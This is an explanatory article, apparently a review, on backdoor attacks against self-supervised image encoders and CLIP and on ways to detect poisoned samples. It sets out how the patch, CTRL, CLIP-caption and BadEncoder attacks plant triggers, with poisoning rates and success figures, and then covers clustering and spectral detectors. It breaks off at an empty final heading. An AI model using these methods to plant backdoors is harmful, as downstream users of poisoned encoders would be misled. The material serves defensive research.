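# Detecting backdoor-poisoned samples in the embeddings of self-supervised models

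## What is a backdoor in a self-supervised encoder?

An image encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a fixed-length list of numbers, called the image's embedding. Developers train it to give similar images similar embeddings, then reuse the same encoder for many jobs, such as sorting photographs or recognising traffic signs. Self-supervised learning trains encoders without human labels by having the network solve a task made from the data itself, such as matching two altered copies of one picture. Developers can therefore train on hundreds of millions of images from the web, few of which anyone looks at first.

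A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in such an encoder. The encoder still gives ordinary images sensible embeddings, but it gives images containing the attacker's chosen pattern, called the trigger, embeddings like those of something else. *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) gives the example of a cat picture with a trigger, which the encoder places among the aeroplanes.

### Embeddings and the contrastive loss

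Real embeddings are long (ResNet-18, a small standard image network, outputs 512 numbers), but three numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two altered copies of a cat photograph get the embeddings a = (2, 1, 2) and b = (1, 2, 2), and an aeroplane gets c = (1, 2, −2). The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of the vectors' lengths.

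$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

All three vectors have length 3. For the two cats, the sum is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so the similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. For a and the aeroplane, the sum is 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, so the similarity is 0. Similarity ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on direction, so doubling every number in an embedding does not change it.

Contrastive learning trains the encoder to make similarities come out this way. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, described SimCLR, a method that many of the attacks and defences in this field start from. SimCLR takes a batch of N images and makes two altered copies of each, by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. Two copies of the same image are a positive pair. For that pair, the other 2(N − 1) copies in the batch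 serve as negatives. The loss for a positive pair (i, j), the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here z_i and z_j are the vectors for the two copies, and k runs over every copy in the batch except i itself, so the denominator includes the positive partner as well as the negatives. The temperature τ, a positive number, sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The fraction lies between 0 and 1, and the loss is zero only if the fraction is 1.

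With a and b as the positive pair, c as the only negative and τ = 0.5, the fraction is about 5.92 / (5.92 + 1) = 0.86 and the loss is 0.16. Lowering τ to 0.1 reduces the loss for the same three vectors to about 0.0001, so training on them further would barely change the encoder.

*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding (2018)* named this family of losses InfoNCE and described it as a classification problem. The model has to pick the true partner from a set of candidates, and the loss is the ordinary classification penalty for its answer. An encoder that gave every image the same embedding could only guess, so its loss would be log(2N − 1), or about 9.0 for a batch of N = 4,096 images.

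SimCLR computes the loss on the output of a small extra network attached to the encoder. Its users discard that network after training, and the embedding is the encoder's own output. Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026) note in their review, *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, that some relatives of SimCLR, such as BYOL, use no explicit negatives.

The loss does not use class labels such as "cat" or "aeroplane", so a defender has no labels to check for signs of tampering. Classes end up in separate regions of embedding space because their members look alike.

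### CLIP, and classifiers on top of embeddings

CLIP applies the same idea to images and their captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. In a batch of N pairs there are N × N ways to match an image with a caption, of which N are real. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real matches and lowers that of the other N² − N. Writing u_j for the embedding of image j and v_j for that of its caption, the loss is

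$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(u_j,v_j)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\mathrm{sim}(u_j,v_k)/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(u_j,v_j)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\mathrm{sim}(u_k,v_j)/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand term measures how well the model picks the caption that goes with image j, and the right-hand term does the same for picking the image that goes with caption j. These captions are the closest thing CLIP has to labels. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so the model had to pick each correct match from among tens of thousands of wrong ones. They learned τ during training along with the model's other parameters.

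An encoder outputs embeddings, so a developer who wants to classify images has to add a classifier. The developer freezes the encoder so its weights no longer change, runs labelled images through it, and trains a small classifier on the resulting embeddings. The simplest kind, a linear classifier, learns a list of weights and an offset for each class. It scores each class by multiplying the embedding by that class's weights and adding the offset, then picks the class with the highest score. In 2020, a linear classifier on frozen SimCLR embeddings reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, matching a ResNet-50 network trained on labels from the start.

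CLIP can classify images without labelled examples. The developer embeds a sentence such as "A photo of a cat" for each class, and the classifier picks the sentence whose embedding is most similar to the image's. Radford and colleagues got 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet with this method, called zero-shot classification.

The embedding is the only information about the image that reaches the classifier. If the encoder places a cat image containing the trigger among the embeddings of aeroplane images, even a classifier trained on clean data will label it "aeroplane".

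### Backdoor, trigger, target class

*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) describes the attacker's aim in terms of an encoder f and a classifier g on top of it. The attacker wants g(f(x)) = y for a clean image x of true class y, and g(f(x*)) = t for an image x* that carries the trigger, where t is the target class, whatever x* really shows. The trigger may be a small square patch or a faint change across the whole picture.

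The requirement on clean images is there for concealment. A backdoor that spoiled ordinary accuracy would show up in the first routine test.

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the classifier assigns to the target class. If the target class is "aeroplane" and the classifier assigns 950 of 1,000 triggered images to it, the rate is 95%. The rate depends on both the encoder and the classifier, so one encoder can have different rates on different tasks. It also needs to be compared with the rate for a clean encoder, because classifiers built on clean encoders make mistakes too. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) reports a test in which the target class was "goose". The classifier mislabelled 10 triggered images as geese with a clean encoder and 2,635 with a backdoored one.

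Their set-up also shows how a poisoned sample differs from a triggered input. A poisoned sample is a training example that the attacker has altered or inserted. In one of their experiments, the poisoned samples were photographs of Rottweilers, the target class, with a patch pasted on. A triggered input is an image given to the finished model. In the same experiment, the triggered inputs were photographs of other things with the same patch.

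### Poisoned data or manipulated training

In data poisoning, the attacker only supplies training data. Carlini and Terzis, in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), call the clean training set X and the attacker's examples P. The victim unknowingly trains on the union of the two. The poisoning rate is the share of that union that comes from P, and it can be very small. Huang, Erfani and colleagues, in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), backdoored CLIP models at a rate of 0.01%, or about 230 of their 2.3 million pairs. Someone looking through the data is unlikely to notice so few. Saha and colleagues point out that inspecting a scraped dataset costs about as much as labelling it, and self-supervision was meant to avoid that cost.

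In training manipulation, the attacker runs the training. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) considers two such attackers: a provider who ships a backdoored encoder, and a third party who downloads a clean encoder, alters it and republishes it. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classifies direct changes to a trained model as "model poisoning".

Detection depends a good deal on whether the attacker poisons the data or runs the training. A data poisoner can't directly control where the victim's training places the embeddings, but an attacker who runs the training can specify the desired embeddings in the loss and add a term that makes them look ordinary. In the second case, the defender may also have only the model's weights, with no poisoned dataset to search.

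### One round of federated averaging

Federated learning adds a third way in. Many participants, called clients, train one model together while each keeps its data at home. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the standard procedure, federated averaging, with phones in mind. Qian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *EmInspector*, apply it to self-supervised encoders, where a round goes like this:

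1. The server picks some of the clients and sends them the current global encoder.
2. Each of these clients trains its copy for a few passes over its own unlabelled images, with a loss such as SimCLR's, and sends the resulting weights back.
3. The server averages the returned weights, counting each client in proportion to the number of images it holds, and the average becomes the new global encoder.

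Client i sends the server its weights θ_i but none of its n_i images. The new encoder's weights are Σ (n_i / n) θ_i, where n is the total number of images held by the clients in that round. If three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 images, their weights count for 10%, 30% and 60% of the average.

A malicious client can poison its own images and otherwise train honestly, or it can change any part of its local training, including the loss. Qian and colleagues found that poisoned images alone had little effect in their experiments, so they focus on clients that the attacker fully controls.

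### Three detection tasks

The literature doesn't consistently define what a detector is supposed to find. Hou and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both use the phrase "Detecting Backdoor Samples" in their titles, but Hou and colleagues look for triggered inputs to a finished encoder, while Huang and colleagues look for poisoned samples in a training set. Finding malicious clients in federated training is a third task. These tasks differ mainly in what the defender can see.

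A defender who searches a training set for poisoned samples has the most access. Huang and colleagues assume this defender has every image and caption and controls the training. The defender can train an encoder on the suspect data just to get embeddings, compare each sample with the others, remove the most suspicious ones and train a new model on the rest. The defender does not know the poisoning rate, the trigger, the target class or which samples are clean.

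Someone trying to detect triggered inputs while the encoder is in use may have far less to work with. Hou and colleagues consider an end user who has downloaded an encoder and knows nothing about its training method or data. This user can run the encoder on any image and can collect public unlabelled images for comparison. The user must judge each input as it arrives and may only ever receive one triggered image, so there may be no group of them to detect.

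A federated server looking for malicious clients receives models but no training data, though it can run its own images through the models. In Qian and colleagues' defence, the server feeds a few unlabelled inspection images to every uploaded encoder and compares the embeddings. Ten images were enough in their experiments with CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The server accepts or rejects each model as a whole, so wrongly rejecting an honest client's model discards everything that client learned in the round.

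Another task, which NIST calls model inspection, is to determine whether a given encoder contains a backdoor. A positive result does not identify any poisoned samples or triggered inputs.

### Scoring a detector

Most detectors score each item and flag those above some threshold. An item is a training sample, an input or a client's model, depending on the task. The table shows a hypothetical detector at four thresholds, on 100 items of which 10 are poisoned.

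| Threshold | Poisoned flagged (of 10) | Clean flagged (of 90) | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6 | 0 | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Middle | 9 | 9 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Loose | 10 | 45 | 100% | 50% | 18% |
| Flag everything | 10 | 90 | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The true positive rate is the share of poisoned items that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are poisoned, which is 9 of 18 at the middle threshold.

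Since the threshold is a choice, researchers often report the AUROC, which covers all thresholds. It is the area under the curve of the true positive rate plotted against the false positive rate at every threshold. Joining the table's points with straight lines gives an AUROC of 0.955. The AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A random detector gets 0.5, and a score well below that means the detector tends to rank clean items above poisoned ones.

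The AUPRC is the area under a plot of precision against the true positive rate. The strict threshold catches the first 60% of the poisoned items at 100% precision, the middle one the next 30% at 50%, and the loose one the last 10% at 18%, so the area is about 0.77. A random detector would get 0.10, the share of poisoned items in the test.

A detector with a high AUROC can still flag many clean items when its threshold is loose enough to catch most of the poison. Some papers therefore also give the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of the poison. For the invented detector, whose AUROC is 0.955, that threshold lies between the middle and loose rows, so catching 95% of the poison means flagging between 10% and 50% of the clean items. Precision and AUPRC also fall as poison gets rarer, even when the detector's two error rates stay the same.

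## How does poisoning change where an encoder places an image?

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a self-supervised encoder by adding a trigger to pictures of only one class, such as a coloured patch on photographs of Rottweilers. Mislabelling pictures would not work, because the training uses no labels. Methods like SimCLR pull together the embeddings of two altered copies of a photograph. Both copies may show the dog and the patch, so the encoder can match them by either. The patch is easier to learn because it looks nearly the same every time, while dogs differ in pose, lighting and background. Saha and colleagues proposed that their attack works because the encoder therefore becomes a good detector of the patch and, since the patch only occurs with Rottweilers, the patch alone is enough to give any image a Rottweiler-like embedding.

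### The patch attack

Saha and colleagues tested this in 2021 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They pasted a patch at random positions on half the images of one target class, about 650 images, for a poisoning rate of 0.5%. They trained encoders with six methods, put a classifier on each, and added the patch to all 5,000 test images. The table gives the number of patched images that the classifier wrongly assigned to the target class, averaged over ten choices of class and patch.

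| Training method | Clean encoder | Backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 |
| MSF | 13 | 830 |
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 |
| MAE | 13 | 82 |
| RotNet | 49 | 63 |
| Jigsaw | 47 | 58 |

The attack success rate therefore averages about 29% for BYOL and 9% for MoCo v2, but it varies widely between targets. With BYOL, the count ranged from 289 when the target was "vacuum cleaner" to 3,682 when it was "gas mask".

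The top three methods all train the encoder to place two altered copies of an image close together. Of the bottom three, MAE fills in hidden parts of an image, RotNet predicts how far an image has been rotated, and Jigsaw puts shuffled pieces in order. This difference fits the explanation, although Saha and colleagues retrained the whole network for MAE, which may also have weakened the backdoor.

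Two further experiments test the explanation more directly. In the first, only one of the two copies carried the patch, and the MoCo v2 count fell from 461 to 52, so the patch has to be something the copies share. In the second, the researchers put the patch on 5% of all training images, chosen at random from every class. That is ten times as much poison, but it only lowered accuracy on patched images from 46.6% to 41.7%. They think this is because the encoder had no single class to associate the patch with.

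The one-copy result is probably compatible with *CorruptEncoder* (2022), even though that paper's attack works best when one random crop of a poisoned image contains only the trigger and the other contains only an object from the target class. In Saha and colleagues' test, the dog was usually visible in both copies, so the encoder could match them by the dog without using the patch. If one crop has only the trigger and the other only the dog, the encoder can match them only by giving the trigger an embedding like the dog's.

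A trigger moves images to a region of embedding space, and that region may cover more than the target class. Saha and colleagues repeated the Rottweiler attack on the full 1,000-class ImageNet at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. The five classes that gained the most patched images were all dog breeds, and Rottweiler ranked fifth.

### A trigger that survives cropping: CTRL

Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, replaced the patch with a faint periodic pattern across the whole image, so almost any crop contains some of it. Their attack, CTRL, adds the pattern by changing the image's frequencies, the fine and coarse ripples that add up to the picture. As before, the poisoned samples are real target-class images with the trigger added.

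They also wrote down a simple model of why the trigger and the class become mixed. Let x be a clean image of the target class and r the trigger. Suppose that the embedding of the combined image x* is a weighted mixture of the two:

$$f(x_*)=(1-\alpha)f(x)+\alpha f(r)$$

The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the trigger's share. Marking the second altered copy with a plus sign, the similarity that training tries to raise is

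$$f(x_*)\cdot f(x_*^+)=(1-\alpha)^2f(x)\cdot f(x^+)+\alpha^2f(r)\cdot f(r^+)+\alpha(1-\alpha)\left[f(x)\cdot f(r^+)+f(r)\cdot f(x^+)\right]$$

The first term compares the image with itself, and the second compares the trigger with itself. The last term compares the trigger with the target-class image, so training can raise the total by making their embeddings similar. With α = 0.6, the first two terms have weights of 0.16 and 0.36, and the two products in the last term have a combined weight of 0.48. Nearly half of the possible similarity therefore comes from giving the trigger an embedding like that of the target class. Real encoders mix embeddings this way only roughly.

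The trigger can also be too strong. Li and colleagues proved that, under idealised assumptions about the encoder, the average similarity between triggered inputs from other classes and clean target-class images is at least

$$\alpha-\frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

where ε is a small non-negative number. If ε is 0.1, this bound peaks at about 0.55 when α is 0.78, then drops to −0.05 when α is 0.95. A falling lower bound doesn't prove that the similarity itself falls, but their measurements of the mixing showed the same rise and fall.

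At a poisoning rate of 1%, CTRL's success rate was 62–85% on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and 20–39% on ImageNet-100, depending on the training method. The paper's headline figure of 99% comes from CIFAR-10, using a trigger that was several times stronger at test time than in the poisoned samples.

Those numbers depend on how the victim alters images during training. Li and colleagues used crops, flips and colour changes but left out blurring, which the original SimCLR recipe includes. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, reran CTRL with blurring at a 0.5% poisoning rate. The attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 11–22%, compared with 40–81% without blurring and 10% for guessing.

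### Captions as labels: the attack on CLIP

An attacker can poison CLIP by giving training images false captions. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis put a small patch on assorted images and paired them with captions about the target class. Training pulls each image's embedding towards that of its caption. Since the patch is the only feature these images share, the encoder learns to place images with the patch near the target class captions.

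CLIP could also match a patched image and its caption by moving the caption's embedding towards the image's, which would leave the image encoder clean. Carlini and Terzis therefore used many different captions. Moving all the captions' embeddings is harder than moving those of the patched images, so the image encoder learns the backdoor.

When 300 of 3 million pairs were poisoned (0.01%), zero-shot classification assigned half of the patched images to the target class. The embeddings of two ordinary images typically had a cosine similarity of 0.1, while those of two patched images averaged 0.78, whatever the images showed. That difference is about five times the standard deviation of similarity between ordinary pairs.

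The number of poisoned pairs mattered more than their share of the data. Three hundred pairs worked about equally well in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million. Larger models were also easier to backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters never acquired the backdoor, while one with 30 million always did. These 2021 experiments used models far smaller than current ones, so the trend with size is more useful than the exact counts.

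### Changing the encoder directly: BadEncoder

In BadEncoder, the attacker modifies an already trained encoder rather than its training set, so there is no poisoning rate. Jia and colleagues retrain the encoder with a three-part loss. One part pulls triggered images towards a reference image of the target class, and the other two keep the reference image and clean images where the clean encoder placed them.

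The attack succeeded 95.0–99.7% of the time across six combinations of datasets, and accuracy on clean images usually changed by less than one percentage point. It needed only one reference image. With clean encoders, the same triggered images were classified as the target 2–46% of the time. The 46% rate was for house-number photographs, where the target, the digit one, was also the most common digit.

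The part of the loss that keeps clean images in place helps conceal the attack and also helps it succeed. Without this part, the attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 9.1%, because the classifier no longer recognised even the reference image as the target class.

### Why poisoned data had a weaker effect, and how that changed in 2025

Chen and colleagues compared the attacks on ImageNet-100 under one set of conditions, with a poisoning rate of 0.5% for all the data-poisoning attacks. SimSiam is closely related to BYOL.

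| Attack | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (Saha and colleagues) | 50.9% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| CTRL (Li and colleagues) | 1.1% | 4.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *CorruptEncoder* | 55.1% | 20.4% | 26.1% | 42.1% |
| Noisy Alignment (Chen and colleagues) | 84.8% | 71.4% | 97.1% | 64.8% |
| BadEncoder (Jia and colleagues) | 97.1% | 98.4% | 94.2% | 95.1% |

The patch attack succeeds far more often here than in Saha and colleagues' own experiments, where its success rate with BYOL was 29%. Li and colleagues used smaller images and patches and got 8% with BYOL, with twice as much poison. Success rates from different papers are not comparable unless the training set-ups match.

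Chen and colleagues explain the gap between BadEncoder and the earlier poisoning attacks by splitting an embedding in two. Let u be the embedding of a target-class image, scaled to length 1, and v the embedding of a triggered image. Part of v points along u and has length a. The rest, written v⊥, is at right angles to u. Then

$$\cos(v,u)=\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+\lVert v_\perp\rVert^2}}$$

If a is 3 and the rest has length 4, the similarity is 0.6. With a unchanged, halving the rest raises the similarity to 0.83, and removing the rest raises it to 1. The rest represents what the picture shows. BadEncoder's loss shrinks it, so the classifier stops recognizing a panda when the trigger is present. The older poisoning attacks only strengthen the link between the trigger and the target class, so the classifier can still recognize the panda from its own features.

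Chen and colleagues' attack, Noisy Alignment, gets a similar shrinking effect from poisoned data alone. In its poisoned images, one random crop often contains the trigger on unrelated content while another contains an object of the target class. The encoder can match the two crops only by ignoring the unrelated content. When Chen and colleagues trained without random cropping, the attack's success rate dropped from 82.3% to 0.9%, which is good evidence for this mechanism. Removing cropping is a poor defence, though, because accuracy on clean images also fell from 66.1% to 36.1%.

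If an encoder ignores the content of triggered images, it will give them all nearly the same embedding. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) notes that backdoored encoders, unlike clean ones, tend to produce such tightly concentrated embeddings. Where these embeddings lie depends on the attack. According to *DSBA* (2026), BadEncoder's triggered images lie far from the clean data, while CTRL's are hard to distinguish from ordinary altered images.

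The effect also occurs without a classifier. In *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) attacked networks that sort unlabelled images into groups. Again, a trigger that survived in both augmented copies of an image became attached to one region of embedding space. A second loss, which trains these networks to put both copies in the same group, strengthened the attachment. The damage varied considerably between datasets.

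### Poisoned images beside their true class

Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, reported what looks like the opposite result. They trained an encoder on poisoned CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, without labels, and their plots showed the poisoned samples beside clean images of their true class. When they trained on the same data with labels, the poisoned samples formed a separate cluster.

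The resulting defence trains the encoder without labels, freezes it, and only then uses the labels to train a classifier. This cut the success rate of BadNets, a well-known attack on labelled training, from 100% to 5.2%. Further steps brought the rate below 1%.

BadNets was designed for labelled data. The attacker adds a patch to pictures of any class and changes their labels to the target class. Only the false label links the patch to the target. Without labels, the data just contain a patch scattered over pictures of many classes. Saha and colleagues found that similar random patches caused a small loss of accuracy but produced no target class. A patched lorry still looks mostly like a lorry, so the encoder places it among lorries.

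The false labels don't explain everything. Huang and colleagues also tested a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned samples are distorted target-class images with a patch and a correct label. These samples lie beside their true class, which is the target class, so on this point the plots are consistent with Saha and colleagues' results. The patch appears only on the target class, which should be enough to create a backdoor, but the success rate with the frozen encoder was only 5.9%.

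The likely reason is that the trigger did not survive training. It was a 2 × 2 pixel square, and Huang and colleagues themselves say that heavy cropping and colour changes damage triggers. Li and colleagues found supporting evidence on CIFAR-10, where the patch attack succeeded 33–53% of the time with the patch at random positions, but did no better than guessing with the patch fixed in a corner, where crops often cut it off. So a trigger must belong to one class and also persist in both copies.

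Huang and colleagues plotted poisoned training images, while Saha and colleagues plotted test images from various classes with the patch added. A patched training image of a Rottweiler can stay among other Rottweilers while a patched test image of a goose moves in among them.

Huang and colleagues excluded attacks on self-supervised learning, arguing that they require control of the training. BadEncoder does require it, but the attacks by Saha and colleagues and by Carlini and Terzis only supply poisoned data. The claim that training without labels yields a "purified" encoder therefore does not extend to those two attacks.

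### Flagging labels that disagree with their neighbours

If false-label poison stays beside its true class, its label will differ from those of the images around it. Wang, Karami and colleagues (2022), in *Training Set Cleansing of Backdoor Poisoning by Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, built a detector on this. It has four steps:

1. Train an encoder on the suspect images with SimCLR, ignoring the labels.
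2. For each image, find its nearest neighbours in embedding space and take a vote of their labels. The number of neighbours is half the size of a class, or 2,500 for CIFAR-10.
3. Reject the image if its own label loses the vote.
4. If the vote against the label was especially clear, put the image back with the winning label.

In a test on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 poisoned images out of 50,000, the vote removed 96.8% of the poisoned images and 11% of the clean ones. This amounted to 968 poisoned images and about 5,400 clean ones, a precision of roughly 15%.

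A classifier trained on the filtered data, which still contained 32 poisoned images, had an attack success rate of 68.9%, against 98.4% with no defence. The relabelling step reduced this to 4.2%, because triggered images with correct labels teach the classifier to ignore the trigger. Accuracy on clean images fell from 94.2% to 92.4%. When an attacker designed the patch to push images towards the target class in a similar encoder, the success rate rose again to as much as 33% against this version of the detector.

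The detector also needs an encoder that separates the classes well. When Wang and colleagues replaced SimCLR with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images, the vote kept only 22% of the clean data.

The detector cannot work on unlabelled images, because it needs a label that can differ from those of the image's neighbours. Adding labels afterwards would not help against the patch attack or CTRL, because someone would label a patched Rottweiler "Rottweiler", and its neighbours are Rottweilers too.

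### Which images have moved?

Li and colleagues' mixing model gives a rough idea of how a poisoned sample differs from a triggered input. In the extreme case, training has given the trigger exactly the same embedding as the target class. A poisoned sample is a target-class image plus the trigger, so with α again set to 0.6, the model mixes two identical embeddings. The image's embedding therefore stays where it was, and its similarity to the target class is 1.

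Adding the trigger to a cat image whose clean embedding has a similarity of 0 to the target class produces an embedding that is 0.4 parts cat and 0.6 parts target. Its similarity to the target class is now 0.6/√(0.4² + 0.6²), or about 0.83, and its similarity to its own clean embedding is only 0.55.

In the patch attack and CTRL, the encoder therefore already places the poisoned training images where their content belongs. Their position need not look odd, so a defender has to look for other signs of tampering, such as how closely they cluster. The attack on CLIP is different because its poisoned images show many different subjects and training pulls them towards the captions.

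A defender can't tell from the embedding alone that a trigger has moved an image, because a triggered picture of a cat that lands among the aeroplanes has an embedding much like an aeroplane's. To detect the move, the defender has to compare the embedding with the picture itself, or with the embedding of the same picture after removing or damaging the trigger.

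## Do poisoned samples form a separate cluster?

In classifiers trained with labels, poisoned samples usually form a separate cluster. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) plotted the embeddings of target-class training images from CIFAR-10 and found two groups, one clean and one poisoned, under a wide range of existing attacks. Latent separability is the assumption that the target class will always split in this way while every other class stays in one piece. A defender who relies on it can examine the classes one at a time, find the one that splits and delete the suspicious group.

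Qi and colleagues give two explanations for the split. One is that if an attacker labels a patched lorry "bird", the network needs a trigger signal strong enough to outweigh the lorry's features, and that signal sets the poisoned embeddings apart. The other is that the network learns two unrelated rules, one for birds and one for patches. Nothing in the loss requires images classified by different rules to have similar embeddings. If the classifier's weights for "bird" are (1, 1), the embeddings (10, 0) and (0, 10) both score 10, although their cosine similarity is 0.

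Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in *Demon in the Variant* that triggers can dominate in this way. They poisoned 0.5% of a set of traffic-sign photographs, using images from a single class, and the trigger then worked on 54.6% of images from all classes. When they pasted the trigger onto random pictures that belonged to no class, the network assigned 98.7% of them to the target class.

### Spectral signatures

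Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned the separation into a score for each training sample:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect data.
2. For each label, compute the embeddings h of all samples with that label and subtract their mean.
3. Find the direction v along which the centred embeddings vary most.
4. Score each sample by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
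5. Remove the samples with the highest scores and retrain. The number removed is 1.5 times the defender's upper estimate of how many are poisoned.

$$\tau_i=\big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

Suppose 90 clean and 10 poisoned images share a label, and the centres of the two groups are 10 units apart. The mean of all 100 images is then 1 unit from the clean centre and 9 from the poisoned centre. If v points along the line between the centres, typical scores are 1 for clean images and 81 for poisoned ones.

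The direction of v depends on the fraction of images that are poisoned. Suppose each group has a variance of 1 along the line between the groups and 5 along another direction, such as the animal's pose. If 10% of the images are poisoned, a gap of 10 between the groups adds 0.9 × 0.1 × 10² = 9 to the variance along the line, for a total of 10, so v points along the line. If only 1% are poisoned, the gap adds 0.99, for a total of about 2. v then points along the pose direction, and the scores no longer separate poisoned images from clean ones.

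Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the groups when

$$\lVert\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poison}}\rVert^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where the μ's are the two centres, ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. With σ² = 5, the required distance is about 17 at 10% poison and 55 at 1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the example with 10 poisoned images works at a distance of 10.

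The main experiments on CIFAR-10 added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. The method usually removed all of them and never left more than 57. After retraining, the attack success rate was within one percentage point of a clean network's. The same calculation failed on raw pixels, so the signal only becomes strong enough to detect in the network's embeddings. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) still computes a similar score.

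### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) splits each class into two clusters. The method takes the output of the network's last hidden layer for each sample, compresses it to about ten numbers, and runs k-means on the results. K-means alternates between assigning each point to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its points.

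K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender needs a way to tell a real split from an arbitrary one. One option is the silhouette score. For each point, let p be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and q its average distance to the other cluster. The point's score is

$$s=\frac{q-p}{\max(p,q)}$$

and the class gets the average over its points. A point with p = 2 and q = 5 scores 0.6, while one with p = 4 and q = 4.2 scores only 0.05. Clean classes in their experiments scored 0.11 or less, and most poisoned classes scored 0.13–0.33, although two scored just 0.09 and 0.10. The defender can also check whether one cluster is unusually small. The most reliable check was to retrain without a cluster and see whether the new network gives its members a different label.

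On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, the clusters matched the clean and poisoned groups with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering raw pixels instead gave 58.6% accuracy.

### SCAn

Tang and colleagues then showed that an attack can defeat activation clustering even when the model is trained with labels. Their trigger works only on images from one source class, because they also added correctly labeled images of other classes with the trigger to the training data. The network can no longer rely on the trigger alone, so the embeddings of poisoned images keep more of the images' content and mix with those of the target class.

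Their own detector, SCAn, uses information from all the classes. It models an embedding as r = μ_t + e, where μ_t is the centre of class t and e is variation, such as pose or lighting, that has the same distribution in every class. SCAn works as follows:

1. From a small clean labelled set, estimate how embeddings vary between classes and within them.
2. For each class in the suspect data, fit a model with one centre.
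3. Fit a second model with two centres and the same variation around each. Start with a random split, estimate the centres, reassign each sample to the group it fits better, and repeat until the groups settle.
4. Compare how well the two models explain the class. If two centres fit much better than one, report the class as poisoned.

To split a class, SCAn projects the class's embeddings onto the direction S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the centres of the two candidate groups and S is the covariance matrix of the normal variation. Suppose the centres differ by 2 along an axis with a normal variance of 4, and by 1 along an axis with a normal variance of 0.25. Dividing each difference by its variance gives weights of 0.5 and 4. The second axis gets eight times the weight, despite the smaller difference, because ordinary images vary little along it. Plain two-way clustering would mostly follow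 the larger difference.

The assumption of shared variation suits faces and traffic signs, but it is less obviously right for CIFAR-10, whose classes include both animals and vehicles.

### STRIP and loss-based isolation

*STRIP* (2019) doesn't look for clusters but relies on the trigger dominating the classifier's prediction. It tests for triggered inputs, though researchers also apply it to training samples. It overlays the suspect image with several other images and measures the entropy of the classifier's predictions, −Σ p log₂ p, where p runs over the class probabilities. Two equally likely classes give an entropy of 1 bit, and a prediction that puts all the probability on one class gives 0. Overlays make the predictions for a clean image less certain, which raises the entropy. If a dominant trigger keeps producing the target class, the entropy stays low.

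Loss-based isolation comes from the Anti-Backdoor Learning defence. A trigger patch is easier to learn than an object such as a bird, so the loss on poisoned samples falls sooner. The defender flags the samples with the lowest loss early in training.

### The same poison with and without labels

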